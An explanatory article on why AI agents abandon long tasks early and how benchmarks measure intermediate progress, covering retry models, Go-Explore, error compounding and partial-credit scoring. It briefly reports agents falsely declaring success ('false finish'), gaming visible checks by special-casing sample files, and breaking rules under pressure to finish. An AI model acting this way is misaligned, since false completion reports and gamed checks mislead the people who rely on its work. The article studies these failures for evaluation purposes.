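# Early abandonment and intermediate progress in long AI agent tasks

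## Agents, long tasks and what counts as giving up

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or searching the web, and reading what comes back. Unlike a chatbot, which answers and waits for the next question, an agent may take several hundred actions before it hands anything over. For most of that time the work looks bad, with half the files edited and the tests failing. Whether the agent produces anything useful depends partly on whether it keeps going. Some agents stop too soon, while others carry on long after they should have stopped, which costs money and can ruin work that was already fine.

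AI agents now work on long tasks. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that in October 2026 its agents worked unaided to finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The figure for March was 23%, but the mix of tasks changed in between, so better choices about what to delegate may explain some of the rise. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports how many steps agents take on long tasks. It gave 15 models 77 tasks, with up to three hours for each, and the models averaged about 262 calls per task, where a call is one round of reading and replying.

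### The loop and the software around it

An agent works in a cycle that starts with a person's instruction. The model reads the instruction and produces an action, usually a line of text such as a command to list the files in a folder. The command runs, and its output, called the observation, is added to the text the model reads before producing its next action. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) draw the same cycle with a memory and point out that a mistake at any stage can carry over into later rounds.

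A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to run the commands. The harness also selects which parts of the history the model sees, since a model can read only a limited amount at once, and determines when the work is over. Faults in the harness can look like faults in the model. *T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work through a command line, describes a case in which two settings did not match and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary of the history failed. The agents kept only a short fragment of the history and began to repeat finished work. The average number of turns rose from 22 to 30, and more attempts at the task hit their time limits.

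A run (called a rollout in papers on training) is one attempt at a task from start to end. Every run has a budget, which is a limit on time, steps, money or tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write). The choice of unit can affect how well a model does. In experiments by Li and colleagues, Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But hy4 took 141 seconds per step, so it got through fewer than 80 steps in three hours. It would do much better under a step limit than under a time limit.

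The verifier is the program or simulator that checks whether the work meets the requirement. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the same benchmark, gave the agent a written instruction and a sealed-off computer environment containing all the code and data. The agent could run a few public checks, which covered file formats and some simple examples. Most of the marks came from hidden cases with harder inputs, such as renamed fields or missing values, so an agent could pass every check it was able to run and still fail.

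Evaluators and trainers turn the verifier's result into a number. Binary reward is 1 for a finished task and 0 for anything else. Dense reward also gives credit for parts of the task that the agent completed.

The last term is horizon, the length of a task, which people measure in two ways. Wang and colleagues define a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions a perfect agent would need to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. This number doesn't depend on how many actions a particular agent takes, so an agent can spend fifty actions failing at a short task. METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses human working time instead. Its "50% time horizon" for a model is how long humans take to complete the software tasks that the model solves half the time. However, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian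 (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty increases much less between three-minute and thirty-minute tasks than between thirty-minute and five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time.

### A broken pipeline

Repair tasks are common in these benchmarks. In 23 of the 77 tasks in version 2.0, the agent has to diagnose and fix a broken analysis or audit pipeline. An invented task of this kind can illustrate most of the important distinctions.

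A weather service collects temperature readings from forty stations. Every night a data pipeline, a chain of programs in which each feeds the next, reads the station files and writes a table of daily averages. The pipeline has broken. An agent gets the code, some sample files, the instruction to repair it, and three hours. The verifier will then run the repaired pipeline on files that the agent has never seen and apply six checks:

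1. The pipeline reads every station file without crashing.
2. It leaves out missing readings.
3. It converts all temperatures to Celsius.
4. It assigns each reading to the right local day.
5. Its daily averages match those of a reference program.
6. It writes the table in the required format.

The agent runs the pipeline and gets an error because the file from station 17 has no column called "temp". It opens the file, finds that this station calls the column "temperature", and adds two lines of code so that the program accepts either name. When it runs the pipeline again, the pipeline crashes because line 212 of the same file has the word "none" instead of a number.

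The first fix has failed to produce a table. None of the six checks passes, so the score is 0 under both binary and dense reward. But the column name did need fixing, and there is now a different error further down the file.

### Four ways to score zero

What the agent does next can go wrong in several ways.

The agent may say that the task cannot be done. For example, it writes that the data from station 17 are corrupt, suggests requesting new copies, and ends the run. The diagnosis is wrong, but anyone who reads the message at least learns that the pipeline is still broken.

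The agent may wrongly declare success. Suppose it gets past both crashes, sorts out the units and dates, runs the pipeline on its sample files, sees a sensible table and reports that the job is finished. The hidden files include a station where the clocks change in spring. Some readings land on the wrong day, so the work fails the fourth check, and it fails the fifth because the averages are then wrong. This is a false completion, and it can do more harm than an admitted failure because the weather service may start publishing the table. Li and colleagues use the narrower term "false finish" for an agent that quits with a score of 0.75 or more while the hidden verifier still rejects the work. On one legal task, seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about twenty minutes left.

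The agent may drop a workable approach for another. After the second crash, it deletes its two lines and starts writing a new pipeline, though a few more repairs would have saved the old one. When the three hours are up, the new program can read all the files but does nothing else. This kind of abandonment is hard to spot because the agent was working until the last minute and the log records only that time ran out. Evaluators who sort failures by what ended the run will miss it. The first Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench sorts unresolved runs into timeouts, early exits and harness errors. It counts an agent that says the task is impossible and one that falsely declares success as early exits, while the agent that switched approaches could be classed as either a timeout or an early exit.

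A run can also end because the budget runs out. Suppose the agent repairs one thing after another, has four checks passing, and is working on the dates when the harness shuts the run down. It makes sense to call this abandonment by the evaluator, who decided in advance that three hours was enough, though the agent may deserve some of the blame if it spent the first two hours rereading the same files. Timeouts like this made up 79% of the unresolved runs in the first version of the benchmark. The limit is often set to save money, and Li and colleagues say they chose three hours because of cost. Other evaluators have chosen differently. In the METR study that introduced time horizons, human testers could fail by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. The models had no time limit and a generous token limit, and failed only by submitting wrong answers,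 according to an engineer's write-up, *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

Binary reward gives all of these runs a zero. Dense reward, with equal weight on each check, gives 0 to the agent that called the task impossible, 0.17 to the one that started over, and 0.67 to both the false completion and the run that ran out of time. Dense reward is more informative, but to distinguish an agent that stopped with an hour left from one that was still working when the harness shut it down, someone has to look at how the run ended as well as the score.

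How a run ends, and therefore how often a model is counted as "giving up", also depends partly on the harness. In the 2.0 version of the benchmark, the harness tests every claim of completion and resumes the run if the claim is false. The agent that overlooked the clock change would be sent back to work, and if it never found the problem, its run would be recorded as a timeout. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measures whether agents break rules when a harness pushes them to finish, and it runs its tasks under two conditions. In one, the run ends when the agent stops. In the other, the harness keeps its standing instructions to complete the task, adds a sentence telling the agent to see it through, and sends the agent back up to six times if it stops early.

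### Whether the stop caused the failure

In any of these runs, stopping may have caused the failure or only ended a run that would have failed anyway. Early abandonment covers only the first case, where the agent or the evaluator ended the run, or the agent dropped a workable approach, even though the agent would have succeeded with further work it was able to do.

It is hard to know what an agent would have done had it continued. The agent that blamed corrupt data might have taught the program to skip the word "none" and moved on to the units, or it might have made the same useless edit forty times. The log up to the moment of stopping could be identical in both cases, so it can't show whether stopping kept the agent from repairing the pipeline or saved two hours of computing.

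One way to find out what a time limit cuts off is to let runs continue past it. Li and colleagues had the verifier score each run every thirty minutes, which shows how an earlier cut-off would have affected the runs that succeeded late. Of the 189 solves they recorded, 42% came after the first hour. A one-hour limit would have turned those successes into failures, all of them caused by the evaluator. However, about 1,030 of the 1,143 runs in the analysis were still unsolved at one hour, and only roughly 8% of these went on to succeed by the third hour. For the other 92% or so, stopping at one hour would not have changed the binary score, though it is unknown whether a fourth hour would have. A short limit can therefore remove a large share of the successes even when most of the runs it stops would not have succeeded in the full time allowed.

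When a run is continued to test whether success was near, "further work within reach" has to be given a limit, such as one more hour, because a great many hopeless runs might eventually succeed with unlimited time and money. A language model can also choose different actions from the same starting point, so a single successful continuation shows only that success was possible. It would be better to save the state of the run when it stops, restart it from there many times with the same extra budget, and count the successes. If a share *p* of the restarts succeed, then stopping at that point loses *p* of a success on average. Many real cases presumably lie somewhere between a doomed run, where *p* is near zero, and a nearly certain success, where *p* is near one.

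How the run resumes also matters. When a harness sends an agent back after a false completion, the agent learns that the verifier rejected its work, which it did not know in the original run. If it then finds the clock change, the result shows what the agent could do with a hint, but not whether it would have looked without one.

More work can also make the result worse. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes agents that had a working script and broke it while fixing a small formatting flaw. A comparison that counted the runs rescued by extra time but not the runs spoiled by it would make stopping look worse than it is.

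The agent that started its pipeline over needs yet another kind of comparison. It never stopped working, so giving it more time would mostly show whether the new program was any good. To find out whether dropping the old program was a mistake, someone would have to go back to the second crash and run both approaches from there with the same budget. Starting over is sometimes the right decision, so changing course does not by itself count against the agent.

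## Why hard goals are reached through intermediate states

The agent repairing the weather pipeline could not have planned all its repairs at the start, because most of the faults were not yet visible. The word "none" on line 212 came up only after the program had accepted the column name, and problems with units and dates would come up only once the program could read all forty files. In many long tasks, solving one problem exposes the next, so an agent that stops at an early failure never sees the later states and has little basis for judging how far away the goal was.

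### The stage model

Suppose an agent must complete *n* stages in order, and each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. An agent that stops at its first failure finishes only if it passes every stage on the first try, which has probability *pⁿ*. With ten stages and *p* = 0.5, that is about 0.1%. Half of these agents never reach stage two, and on average they complete about one stage out of ten.

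If the agent instead gets up to *k* tries per stage, it gets stuck at a stage only if all *k* tries fail, which has probability *(1 − p)ᵏ*. It therefore completes the whole task with probability *(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)ⁿ*. With five tries per stage, the agent gets through each stage 97% of the time and finishes the task 73% of the time, although its success rate per attempt is the same as that of the agent that finished 0.1% of the time. On average, it uses fewer than twenty of the fifty possible attempts.

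This calculation assumes that a finished stage stays finished. If it does, and the agent can retry without limit, each stage takes 1/*p* attempts on average and the whole task takes *n/p*, which is 20 in the example. If every failure instead sends the agent back to stage one, it needs ten successes in a row. Let *E(m)* be the average number of attempts needed to get *m* successes in a row. The agent first has to get *m* − 1 in a row and then make one more attempt, which fails with probability 1 − *p* and sends it back to zero. So *E(m) = E(m − 1) + 1 + (1 − p)E(m)*, which rearranges to *E(m) = (E(m − 1) + 1)/p*. When *p* = 1/2, the average is 2, 6, 14 and 30 attempts for one to four stages, and 2,046 for ten.

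How much saved progress helps depends heavily on the number of stages and their difficulty. If each attempt at a stage succeeds 90% of the time, completing ten stages takes on average about 11 attempts with saved progress and 19 if every failure means starting over, a small difference. With twenty stages and a 50% success rate, it takes 40 attempts with saved progress and about 2.1 million without. Real agents rarely lose everything when they start over, since they can still use what they learned, so the true number of attempts presumably lies somewhere in between.

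### What the model assumes

The stage model assumes that the agent notices its failures, that failed attempts do no damage and can be retried, and that every stage is solvable (if one isn't, extra tries only waste money). It also assumes that attempts are independent, which is false for language models.

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) gives some idea of how far repeated attempts can fall short of what independence would predict. A coding agent from the company Verdent solved 76.1% of the software bugs in a standard test set on its first attempt. If attempts were independent, it should have solved 98.6% within three, but it solved only 81.2%. Yang's explanation is that a failed attempt stays in the text the model reads and contaminates the next one. A mathematical model of this fits the data almost perfectly, but Yang fitted its key parameter to the same pair of scores, so the good fit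 is hardly evidence. For another agent, USEagent, the same calculation predicted 86.7% within five attempts, and the agent managed 49.5%. Each of its attempts started fresh, so nothing could have carried over between them, and Yang attributes the shortfall to some tasks being much harder than others. Uneven difficulty could explain much of Verdent's shortfall too, since an agent given a set of half trivial and half impossible tasks would solve 50% however many times it tried.

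Retries can also fail because they repeat the same attempt, and extra tries help only if they differ. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested what six small language models do after a command fails. Among four candidate commands, the models gave the faulty one a probability of 0.06 before the attempt and 0.54 after seeing it fail with an error message. Most of the effect came from having the command's text in the history, since a model tends to copy what is there. Yang recommends clearing the history before a retry, but when Gumaan deleted the failed attempt, the models repeated themselves 2.6 times as often. That makes sense, because a model that always picks its most likely action will pick the same one again in exactly the same situation. Replacing the command with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters,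 far fewer than the models behind leading agents, so the numbers may not carry over.

### Go-Explore

Work on old video games shows how much saved progress can help. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge was for years a notorious problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. A player has to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Pitfall, another Atari game, is even harder, with 32 rewards scattered over 255 rooms. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) suggested two reasons why earlier programs did so badly on these games.

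Many earlier programs earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, and the bonus shrank with each visit. This can cause a problem called detachment. For example, a program that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, wander by chance into the east maze, and explore all of that. By then it has forgotten how to get back to where it left off in the west, and it has already used up the bonuses along the way, so no bonus leads it back to the unexplored half.

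The other is derailment, in which a program has found a promising state but can't get back to it. These programs mix random moves into their play to discover new things, but the random moves also interfere with returning to a state they've already found. If the route back takes 300 exact moves, and each has a 1% chance of being replaced by a random move that ruins the attempt, the program will arrive only about 5% of the time.

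Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping a list of places it has been:

1. It starts an archive that contains only the opening state of the game.
2. It picks a state from the archive, with a preference for promising ones, such as those it has seldom visited.
3. It returns to that state without exploring on the way. In a simulator it can simply load the saved state.
4. It explores from there. In the Atari experiments, this meant 100 random moves.
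5. It adds any new states to the archive, along with the moves that led to them. If it has found a shorter or higher-scoring route to a state it already knew, it keeps the better route.

It then goes back to step 2. Since the game has too many states to store, the program shrinks each screen to a tiny grey image and treats screens that look the same at that size as one state. Exploration produces lists of moves that worked once. A second phase trains a player to imitate the best lists while the game varies slightly, so that it can cope with such changes.

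*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports that Go-Explore's trained players averaged 43,791 on Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 11,618 for the best previous program and 4,753 for an average human. On Pitfall they averaged 6,954, slightly above the human average of 6,463, and no previous program had scored any points under the same test conditions. When the researchers defined states by the character's room and position (plus the level and keys in Montezuma's Revenge), the averages rose to about 1.7 million on Montezuma's Revenge and 102,571 on Pitfall. The exploration still consisted of random button presses. Random presses rarely get far from the start of the game, but they don't need to if each burst begins from a state that an earlier burst reached.

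A robotics experiment in the 2021 paper is stronger evidence than high scores alone that detachment and derailment held the earlier programs back. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and it received a reward only at the end. The researchers also ran a comparison program that earned bonuses for novelty and used the same description of states as Go-Explore. It discovered how to grasp the object in all 20 runs, but in 18 of them its grasps numbered at most a tenth of its touches. It could not reliably return to the step it had found, as expected if derailment was the problem. It never earned the reward, while Go-Explore's trained arm put the object on the shelf in 99% of trials.

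An agent that can reload saved states may find a route that works only by luck. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a busy highway. If the robot can save after every lucky dodge, it will eventually reach the other side, but its route will be useless the next day, when the cars are in different places. A longer route over a bridge would have been better. They also built a version that has to play its way back to each state, which makes it less likely to keep routes that depend on luck. Using the richer description of states, this version scored 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, so the method doesn't depend on being able to reload the game. Some tools let language-model agents restore saved files and program states, but an agent can't undo an email it has sent.

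### When progress looks like a loss

An agent can return to a promising state only if it recognises one, and the score may not help it do so. Rewards in Montezuma's Revenge are sparse, so the player seldom gets feedback. Deceptive rewards are more troublesome because they favour the wrong actions. Pitfall has both sparse and deceptive rewards. Many moves lose a few points, so programs that learn from the score learn to stand still or shuffle back and forth near the start. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a rescue robot told to find survivors and avoid damage to itself. Early exploration is much more likely to damage the robot than to find anyone, so the robot may learn to stay where it is.

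In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) give the example of a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when its victim pulls. To escape, the victim has to push both fingers further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. Lehman and Stanley call states that lead to the goal "stepping stones" and argue that these need not score well. In their maze experiments, they evolved programs that steered a robot towards an exit. The usual method keeps the programs that get closest to the exit, but in a maze with dead ends, this discards the intermediate solutions that would have led to the goal (*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, 2012). Lehman and Stanley also tried a method that ignored the exit and kept any program that behaved in a new way, and it found the exit in significantly fewer trials.

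The maze was designed to be misleading, so the result is little evidence of how often real tasks are. Searching for novelty also has limits outside mazes. Software, for example, can be broken in endless new ways, whereas a maze has only so many places to be. Lehman and Stanley say that the method is no panacea.

Still, something similar could easily happen to the pipeline agent. Suppose it judged its progress by the number of errors in the log. The log starts with one error because the program crashes at the first bad file. The agent then changes the program to record bad lines and continue, and the log now shows sixty errors from across the forty stations. The pipeline is closer to working, but an agent that undoes any change that raises the error count would undo this one. In the stage model, it would be mistaking a success for a failure, and more tries won't help if it discards every success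 this way.

### Small errors over many steps

A longer run gives an agent more chances to make a mistake without noticing, so patience alone may not be enough to finish a long task.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive a simple formula for how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose that an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake. The chance that it gets *H* steps right in a row is *pᴴ*. To find the horizon, here counted in steps, at which it succeeds with probability *s*, set *pᴴ = s* and take logarithms:

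*H = ln(s) / ln(p)*

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it can manage about 693 steps with the same chance of success. For an 80% chance, the figures are about 22 and 223. Cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent manage about ten times as many steps, so an improvement that looks negligible on a short test can matter a lot on a long task. The models in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 averaged about 262 calls per task. If a single bad call were fatal, an agent with 99% accuracy would complete a task of that length about 7% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would complete it about 77% of the time.

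An agent that never notices its mistakes succeeds no more often than one that quits after its first mistake, but costs more to run.

Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached, and at every turn named one word and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the formula, its accuracy averaged at most about 95.5% per turn, so it must have become less accurate after the first turn.

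Part of the decline came from the growing length of the text. To test whether the models' own mistakes also contributed, the researchers rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The researchers scored each turn on whether the model had correctly updated its previous total, so an old mistake did not automatically make a new answer wrong. Larger models handled long histories better but were still prone to making more mistakes after seeing earlier ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue the patterns in a text, so a history full of mistakes makes further mistakes more likely.

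However, the effect disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. Qwen3 models in this mode were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. GPT-5, another reasoning model, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, or roughly one uncorrected error per 10,000 steps. Self-conditioning may therefore matter less for agents that use reasoning models. Sinha and colleagues also examined failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. However, they were looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, which can happen for other reasons.

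Telling models to verify their previous total at every turn was only a partial remedy. The Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of room for text. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

### Retrying depends on noticing

The stage model can include unnoticed errors. Suppose the agent notices a failed attempt with probability *d*. If it doesn't notice, it moves on with the mistake still in place and the task is lost. With no limit on tries, its chance of getting through a stage is *p + p(1 − p)d + p(1 − p)²d² + …*, which adds up to *p / (1 − (1 − p)d)*. For ten stages at even odds, the chances of finishing the whole task are:

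| Tries per stage | Agent notices every failure | Agent notices nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 26% | 15% |
| 5 | 73% | 32% |
| 10 | 99% | 38% |
| No limit | 100% | 39% |

An agent that misses one failure in ten can never succeed more than 39% of the time, however large its budget. If it missed one in a hundred, the limit would be about 91%. Past a certain point, money is better spent on checking than on more attempts.

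Agents often miss errors. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang et al., 2026) uses a benchmark in which agents look up values and enter them in a grid, for example to plan a week's meals and venues. Agents declared that they had finished in 1,074 runs, and in 393 of those (37%) the grid contained a wrong value. The software had correctly confirmed that the value was entered, but nothing indicated to the agent that it was wrong.

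The researchers also froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through the task, after the agent had entered a wrong value, and had another model take over. With a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. Because the note also supplied the answer, noticing the mistake alone would probably help by less than 15 points. In another condition, the researchers altered the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, but left the wrong one in the grid. The success rate was then 44%, compared with 50% for the unaltered history, so hiding a mistake that still needed fixing was worse than leaving it visible.

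Agents recover from many errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents that operate computers and websites. The agents recovered from 54.8% of errors in the computer tasks and 32.8% in the web tasks, typically within two or three steps. Agents that recovered from all their errors completed the task 60.0% of the time. Those that recovered from only some completed it 18.0% of the time, no better than the 20.6% for agents that recovered from none. The stage model would predict something like this, because in that model one remaining error is enough to spoil the result. Easier tasks probably also have errors that are easier to fix, which could explain part of the pattern. The model is too strict, though. Some agents finished their tasks with errors still in place, and in 172 of the 725 recoveries the agent showed no sign of having noticed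 the error.

Whether an agent notices a mistake depends a good deal on whether it gets an outside signal, such as an error message. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit errors, some by retrying until a command worked, but they tended to leave out steps when no error message prompted them. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unaided and sometimes make it worse. Corrections that draw on an outside check do better. Both of the pipeline agent's crashes came with an error message and a line number, but the clock change produces a plausible table with a few readings on the wrong day. Retrying will not fix this, so the agent has to think to check the averages for a day in spring.

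## How partial progress is measured

The error count was a poor guide for the pipeline agent, because it went up when the pipeline got closer to working. To measure progress on long tasks, evaluators usually split the requirement into parts instead, check each part, and combine the results into one number. How they do this can change the number a lot, even when the agent's work stays the same.

### Graded subtasks

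In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the verifier gives each subtask *k* a score *rₖ* between 0 and 1, based on the files, outputs and test results that the agent leaves behind. Each subtask also has a weight *wₖ*, and the total score is the weighted average:

*R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ*

By default Li and colleagues make all the weights equal, though they give the final goal more weight where they think it needs it. They use three kinds of check:

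- A binary check gives 1 or 0, for example for whether a service responds on the right port.
- A continuous check gives credit for getting close. An agent that has to reproduce a published measurement gets 1 if its value is within a set tolerance, and less the further off it is.
- A repeated-episode check takes the share of successes over many attempts, such as the levels of a game, so a single lucky win earns little.

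These choices can change the scores on the weather pipeline's six checks considerably. With equal weights and binary checks, the agent that overlooked the clock change and the one that ran out of time both score 4/6 = 0.67, as before. Suppose the first agent's daily averages are right for 39 of the 40 stations and the second agent's for only 10. If the fifth check gives credit for each station that matches, the first agent gets 39/40 = 0.975 on it and the second gets 10/40 = 0.25. An evaluator who considers correct averages the pipeline's sole purpose might also triple the weight of that check.

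| How the evaluator scores the daily averages | Overlooked the clock change | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, normal weight | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| By station, normal weight | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| All or nothing, triple weight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| By station, triple weight | 0.87 | 0.59 |

All four rules are defensible, and the same program can score from 0.50 to 0.87 depending on which is used. *R* is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the checks behind it, and an *R* of 0.6 may represent much less progress on one task than on another.

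The checks must also be hard to pass by cheating. An agent could write a special case for every sample file and still produce a pipeline that breaks the following night. This is one reason the benchmark includes hidden cases. Li and colleagues require a reference solution that scores 1.0 on all of them, which shows that the task can be solved.

### What binary scoring hid

The first version of the benchmark ran 17 models once on each of 46 tasks, for a total of 782 runs. A run passed if *R* was at least 0.95.

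| Final score | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 50 | 6.4% |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 491 | 62.8% |
| Below 0.05 | 241 | 30.8% |

Binary scoring gives all 732 runs in the last two rows a zero. Ninety of these were near-misses, which Li and colleagues define as runs that scored at least 0.75 but less than 0.95. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed no tasks but had five near-misses, the best of which scored 0.94. The 0.95 pass mark is somewhat arbitrary. Raising it to 1.0 halves the average pass rate to 3.2% and leaves ten of the 17 models with no passes.

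Most failures were not close, however. For every model, the runs that hit the time limit had a mean score between 0.10 and 0.35.

Li and colleagues also argue that dense scores are necessary to rank the models, because these scores separate models with the same number of passes. Dense scores and pass counts give different rankings, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (identical rankings would give 1). But some of the score differences that break the ties are small. The models with exactly one pass had mean scores from 0.27 to 0.32, and with one run per task, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

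Version 2.0 added 30 "reconstruction" tasks, in which the agent has to copy the behaviour of a hidden program, such as one that simulates the acoustics of a room. Li and colleagues run the program under various settings, show the agent the inputs and outputs for six, and hold back three for grading. A six-stage scale gives partial credit. Across these tasks, the average score was 0.221 under binary scoring and 0.653 under dense scoring.

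If every solved run scores 1 on the ladder, the unsolved runs must have averaged (0.653 − 0.221)/(1 − 0.221), or about 0.55. Li and colleagues conclude that binary scoring discards a lot of information about intermediate progress. This conclusion holds if the lower stages are hard to reach. If an agent could get half the marks for a program that runs and writes its output in the right format, 0.55 would be much less impressive.

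### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without looking at the original code. Each agent had to supply a script to reproduce the paper's results. The researchers ran the script on a fresh machine, which made it harder for an agent to present numbers it had typed in by hand as results.

The grading rubric for each paper is a tree. The top requirement is broad, such as having reproduced the paper's main contributions. It splits into narrower requirements, which split again until an expert could check each one in less than 15 minutes. These final requirements, called leaves, are graded pass or fail. Every other requirement gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If a branch is worth a quarter of the total and a leaf is worth a fifth of that branch, the leaf is worth 5% of the total.

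The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves altogether, from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. They come in three types:

- 3,674 leaves ask whether the agent's code looks like a correct implementation of something in the paper.
- 4,076 ask whether a particular experiment actually ran.
- 566 ask whether the results match the paper's.

The last type would be enough in principle, because a paper has been replicated if its results match. Starace and colleagues included the other two so that agents could earn partial credit for incomplete replications.

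Grading one attempt by hand took experts tens of hours, so a language model does the grading for about $66 per attempt. To test this judge, the researchers compared its grades with human grades on partial replications of five papers. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which falls when the judge passes work that should fail or fails work that should pass. The judge scored 0.83 overall, while random grading scored 0.49. It did best when grading whether results matched the paper's (0.94) and worst when grading code (0.72).

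Agents earn most of their points for code, which the judge grades least reliably. With a harness that didn't let it stop early, OpenAI's o1 earned 43.3% of the available points for code, 4.5% of those for running experiments and 0.0% of those for matching results.

### Half the points may not be half the work

That total was 24.4% for o1, which had written a fair amount of plausible code. Few of the required experiments had run, however, and essentially none of the results matched, so the score does not mean that o1 was a quarter of the way to replicating the papers. Starace and colleagues state that they weighted requirements by importance, which may have little to do with difficulty. They also found that o1's scores on a cheaper variant that grades only code were weakly correlated with its full scores (*r* = 0.48), even though code also counts towards the full score.

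The weather pipeline has the same problem. Reading all forty files and finding the clock change each count as one check, but the first may take the agent ten minutes, while the second may take two hours or never happen.

Partial scores can also stay high when agents finish almost no tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 office and professional tasks on a desktop computer, averaging about 27 checkpoints each. The best agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had an average partial score of 54.8% but completed 20.6% of the tasks. On the longest tasks, completion fell almost to zero while partial scores remained high.

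Some of this is the same compounding as in the stage model. An agent that passes each checkpoint 95% of the time, independently of the others, has an average partial score of 95% however many checkpoints there are. But it passes all of them only 25% of the time if there are 27, and 8% if there are 50. Real checkpoints aren't independent, since one early mistake can cause several to fail. Still, a low completion rate on long tasks doesn't by itself show that agents get worse at the individual parts as tasks get longer.

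*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) recommends calculating this expected drop first and looking for a further explanation only if agents do worse than expected. The paper cites a benchmark on which agents scored about 80% or more on milestones attempted separately, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. Compounding alone can produce a drop of about this size, since an agent with an 80% chance at each of four successive milestones would pass all four only 41% of the time.

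Easy checks can also make a score misleading. *OSWorld 2.0* audited its tasks for loopholes and for checkpoints that an agent could pass without making meaningful progress. In one example, the task asks for the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the places along the way, so a driving route would earn credit. The audit also covered graders that reject good work over harmless formatting differences. Such audits make it less likely that the 54.8% comes mostly from easy checks, but they can't rule it out.

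Comparing the agent's work with what it was given also helps. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 research and engineering tasks in which the agent improves a program that works but performs poorly. The verifier scores the result relative to both the starting program and an expert's solution, which should keep agents from getting much credit for what was already there.

An evaluator also has to decide how to score progress that the agent later destroys. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) points out that a score based on the highest progress reached does not reflect later losses, while a score based on the current state does.

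### Close to the goal but stuck

Even a fair count of finished parts may poorly predict whether the agent will finish the rest. Suppose one pipeline agent discards the hour of each reading early on, because it needs only daily averages. Its program passes four checks, but it can't assign readings to the right local day without the hour, so the agent will have to rewrite most of its work. Another agent keeps the hour and passes only three checks, but it is closer to finishing because it needs just two small changes to pass the rest.

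To decide whether to continue a run, it would be more useful to know the chance of success from here. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, define the ideal value of an unfinished run in this way:

*V(h) = Pr(the run eventually succeeds | h)*

Here *h* is everything that has happened in the run so far, and the probability assumes that the same agent continues. This probability is essentially *p* from the restart test, the share of restarts that succeed. It depends on both the agent and the state of the work, because one model may be unable to fix a program that another could repair in ten minutes.

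Each direct estimate of *V* takes many complete runs. Yao and colleagues instead had a language model score unfinished coding runs against a rubric, with criteria such as whether the agent had found the relevant code or recovered from a wrong idea. They then compared pairs of runs on the same task in which one run succeeded and the other failed. During a training experiment, the successful run received the higher score in 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, where guessing would get about 50%.

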